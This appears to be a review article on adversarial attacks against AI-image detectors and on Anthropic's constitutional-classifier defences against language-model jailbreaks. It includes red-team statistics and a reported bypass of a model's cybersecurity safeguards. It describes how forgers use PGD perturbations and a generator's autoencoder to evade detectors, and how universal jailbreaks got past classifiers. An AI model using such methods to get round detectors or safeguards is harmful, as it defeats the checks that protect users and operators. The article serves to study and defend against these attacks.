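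A budget of 16/255 is fairly large, and Eddoubi and colleagues do not call the changes imperceptible. With full access, a budget of 8/255 was enough to reduce every AUC to 3% or less. JPEG compression weakened the transferred attacks, especially against CLIP-based detectors, but did not stop them, even though the researchers had not designed the changes to survive compression.

They also tested two commercial services on 50 altered images. Sightengine identified 33 of the originals as generated but none of the altered versions. Hive identified 30 of the originals and 22 of the altered versions. The sample is small, and both services missed at least a third of the generated images before any attack.

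### Attacks on reconstruction

*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested three reconstruction-based detectors, DIRE, AEROBLADE and LaRE², on images from four generators. With full access, 100 steps of APGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all three to nearly 0%.

They then transferred attacks to detectors that used a different method and different training images. Average accuracy was between 49% and 52%, which is no better than guessing. However, this is weaker evidence of successful forgery than it looks, because the detectors often reached this figure by giving every image the same label. A detector that labels every image "real" lets all the generated ones through, but one that labels every image "generated" stops the forger, even though it is useless to its operator.

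Jiang and colleagues blame the small size of the reconstruction errors. They compared the change that an attack causes in a detector's measurements, $\phi$, with the measurements themselves:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{adv}})-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}$$

For DIRE, $\rho$ averaged about 0.9, meaning the attack changed the signal by nearly its own size. This left little usable signal for adversarial training, and DIRE's robust accuracy stayed at 0% for three generators and reached 3.4% for the fourth. LaRE², whose measurements changed less, reached 23% to 39% for three generators and 90% for the fourth, FLUX. Cleaning images with a diffusion model before testing them made detection worse because it erased the small errors that the detectors rely on. Accuracy on unaltered images fell to between 51% and 63%.

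*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) describes a further problem with training-free detectors. Such a detector works best when it uses the autoencoder of the generator that made the image. A forger who ran an open generator already has that autoencoder, and so has close to white-box access without knowing anything else about the detector. To evade detection, the forger uses PGD to find a small change to the image that raises its reconstruction error. In the example above, raising the error from 0.01 to 0.04 would make the image pass for a photograph.

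Demchenko and colleagues attacked AEROBLADE and two newer detectors by altering only the generated images. Perturbation budgets of 3/255 or 4/255 were generally enough to push the AUC to 50% or below. The attack also transferred between autoencoders and still worked after compression and blurring. The evidence comes from 300 generated and 100 real images. Forgers who use a closed generator may not have its autoencoder. One detector did better when it also used the generator's diffusion network, but the attack had not targeted that part.

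### How a screen for a language model works

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes bypass this training with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. The most worrying kind is a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most harmful questions in a field. A separate classifier can block harmful exchanges even when the model would answer.

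Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built such a classifier. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then writes example questions and answers for each category. The researchers vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and imitating known attacks. They also add ordinary harmless requests so that the classifier does not learn to block everything that mentions chemistry. If a new threat appears, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

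The first version used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the answer as the model produced it. After each token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore start reading without waiting for the whole answer to be checked.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with a single one that evaluates the question and answer together, because an answer can be hard to judge without its question. To save computation, they first screen exchanges with a linear probe, a weighted sum of values that the guarded model already computes as it generates text. By their estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a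 small separate model.

A single odd token could set off the probe, so the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −3.25, which still counts as harmless. The system sends an exchange to the larger classifier only if the probe finds it suspicious, and then combines the two scores:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

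The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the full system marked 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

### Refusals, computing costs and red-team results

Anthropic first tested a strict prototype by paying outsiders to attack it, a practice called red teaming. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

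A later version was less strict and used less compute than the earlier one. On 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, it lowered the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute by 23.7% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error for a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public, and on the sixth and seventh days four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The public test was harder for the classifier than the automatic one because people could learn from each refusal.

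Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
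| Question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The new design saves a large and easily measured amount of computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The new design may explain little of that fall, since the researchers' rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

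The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have been expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The three newer designs combined provide better evidence of an improvement, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first design's rate. But the forbidden questions, rewards and guarded models varied. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design that has no probe, though this took substantial effort.

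### No agreed budget and no exact measure of success

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that robustness has become harder to define, achieve and test as research has moved from image classifiers to language models. A cat usually remains recognisable under a perturbation budget of 8/255, so a classifier that changes its label has made an error. But a language model should never explain how to build a weapon, whatever the prompt looks like, so there is no natural limit on the prompt, and researchers generally let attackers write anything. Detectors of AI-made images have a similar problem, because a generated image is still generated however much it is altered. The budget limits only the visible damage, and a forger may accept more damage than researchers do.

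Success is also harder to measure. It is easy to check whether a label is wrong, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers often leave this to another language model. Rando and colleagues warn that such a judge may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. A screen that resembles the judge can also get a nearly perfect score, because both miss the same harmful answers. Even with a good judge, the result depends on what researchers count as success. Cunningham and colleagues found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the first design, but only four of those attacks worked on all eight questions.

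Gradient search works poorly on text, and people still find many of the strongest attacks by hand. A red-team result therefore depends on the testers' skill, pay and time, none of which is standardized. Companies also update their models and classifiers without announcing it, so other researchers may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

A dispute in June 2026 showed that bypassing these classifiers can have consequences outside research. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers got past the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. The US government then placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws, but there was no accepted scale for judging its severity.

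Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. By this measure, the same jailbreak can become less serious over time. One that revealed the software flaw Log4Shell would have scored high before the flaw became public in 2021 but would score 0 today.

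### The case for layers and fast repair

Anthropic argues that a classifier need not be perfect if other safeguards surround it, such as the model's own training, limits on who gets access, and later analysis of usage for signs of misuse. Anthropic also pays for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. Its public demonstration lacked some of these protections. The classifiers stayed fixed for the whole week, and an automatic grader told participants whether the answers they obtained were good enough. A real attacker would have to find that out by trying the instructions.

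Monitoring could make an attack much harder. Suppose an operator closes an account after 50 blocked attempts, and finding a bypass takes 198,000 attempts, nearly all of them blocked. The attacker would need about 4,000 accounts. As with the detectors that keep a record of queries, this protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

Repair was fast in the June 2026 case. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted its controls. The new classifier also flagged more harmless programming requests. As a safety margin, Anthropic had already set Fable 5's screen to block many requests that were probably harmless and have a less capable model answer them. Such margins can shrink later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the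 number of biology questions diverted to the less capable model by about 85%.

Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems protect users, but say that complexity and secrecy make rigorous testing harder. They also distinguish reducing average failures from securing a system against the worst case, where they see little progress. Operators can begin repairs only after they learn of a bypass, and they cannot take back an answer that someone has already received. A US government testing centre examined Fable 5's safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extremely strong, but this is not a published measurement that others can check.

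Layered defenses also help less with image detectors, because a forger can prepare a transfer attack using downloaded detectors or autoencoders and upload the image only once.
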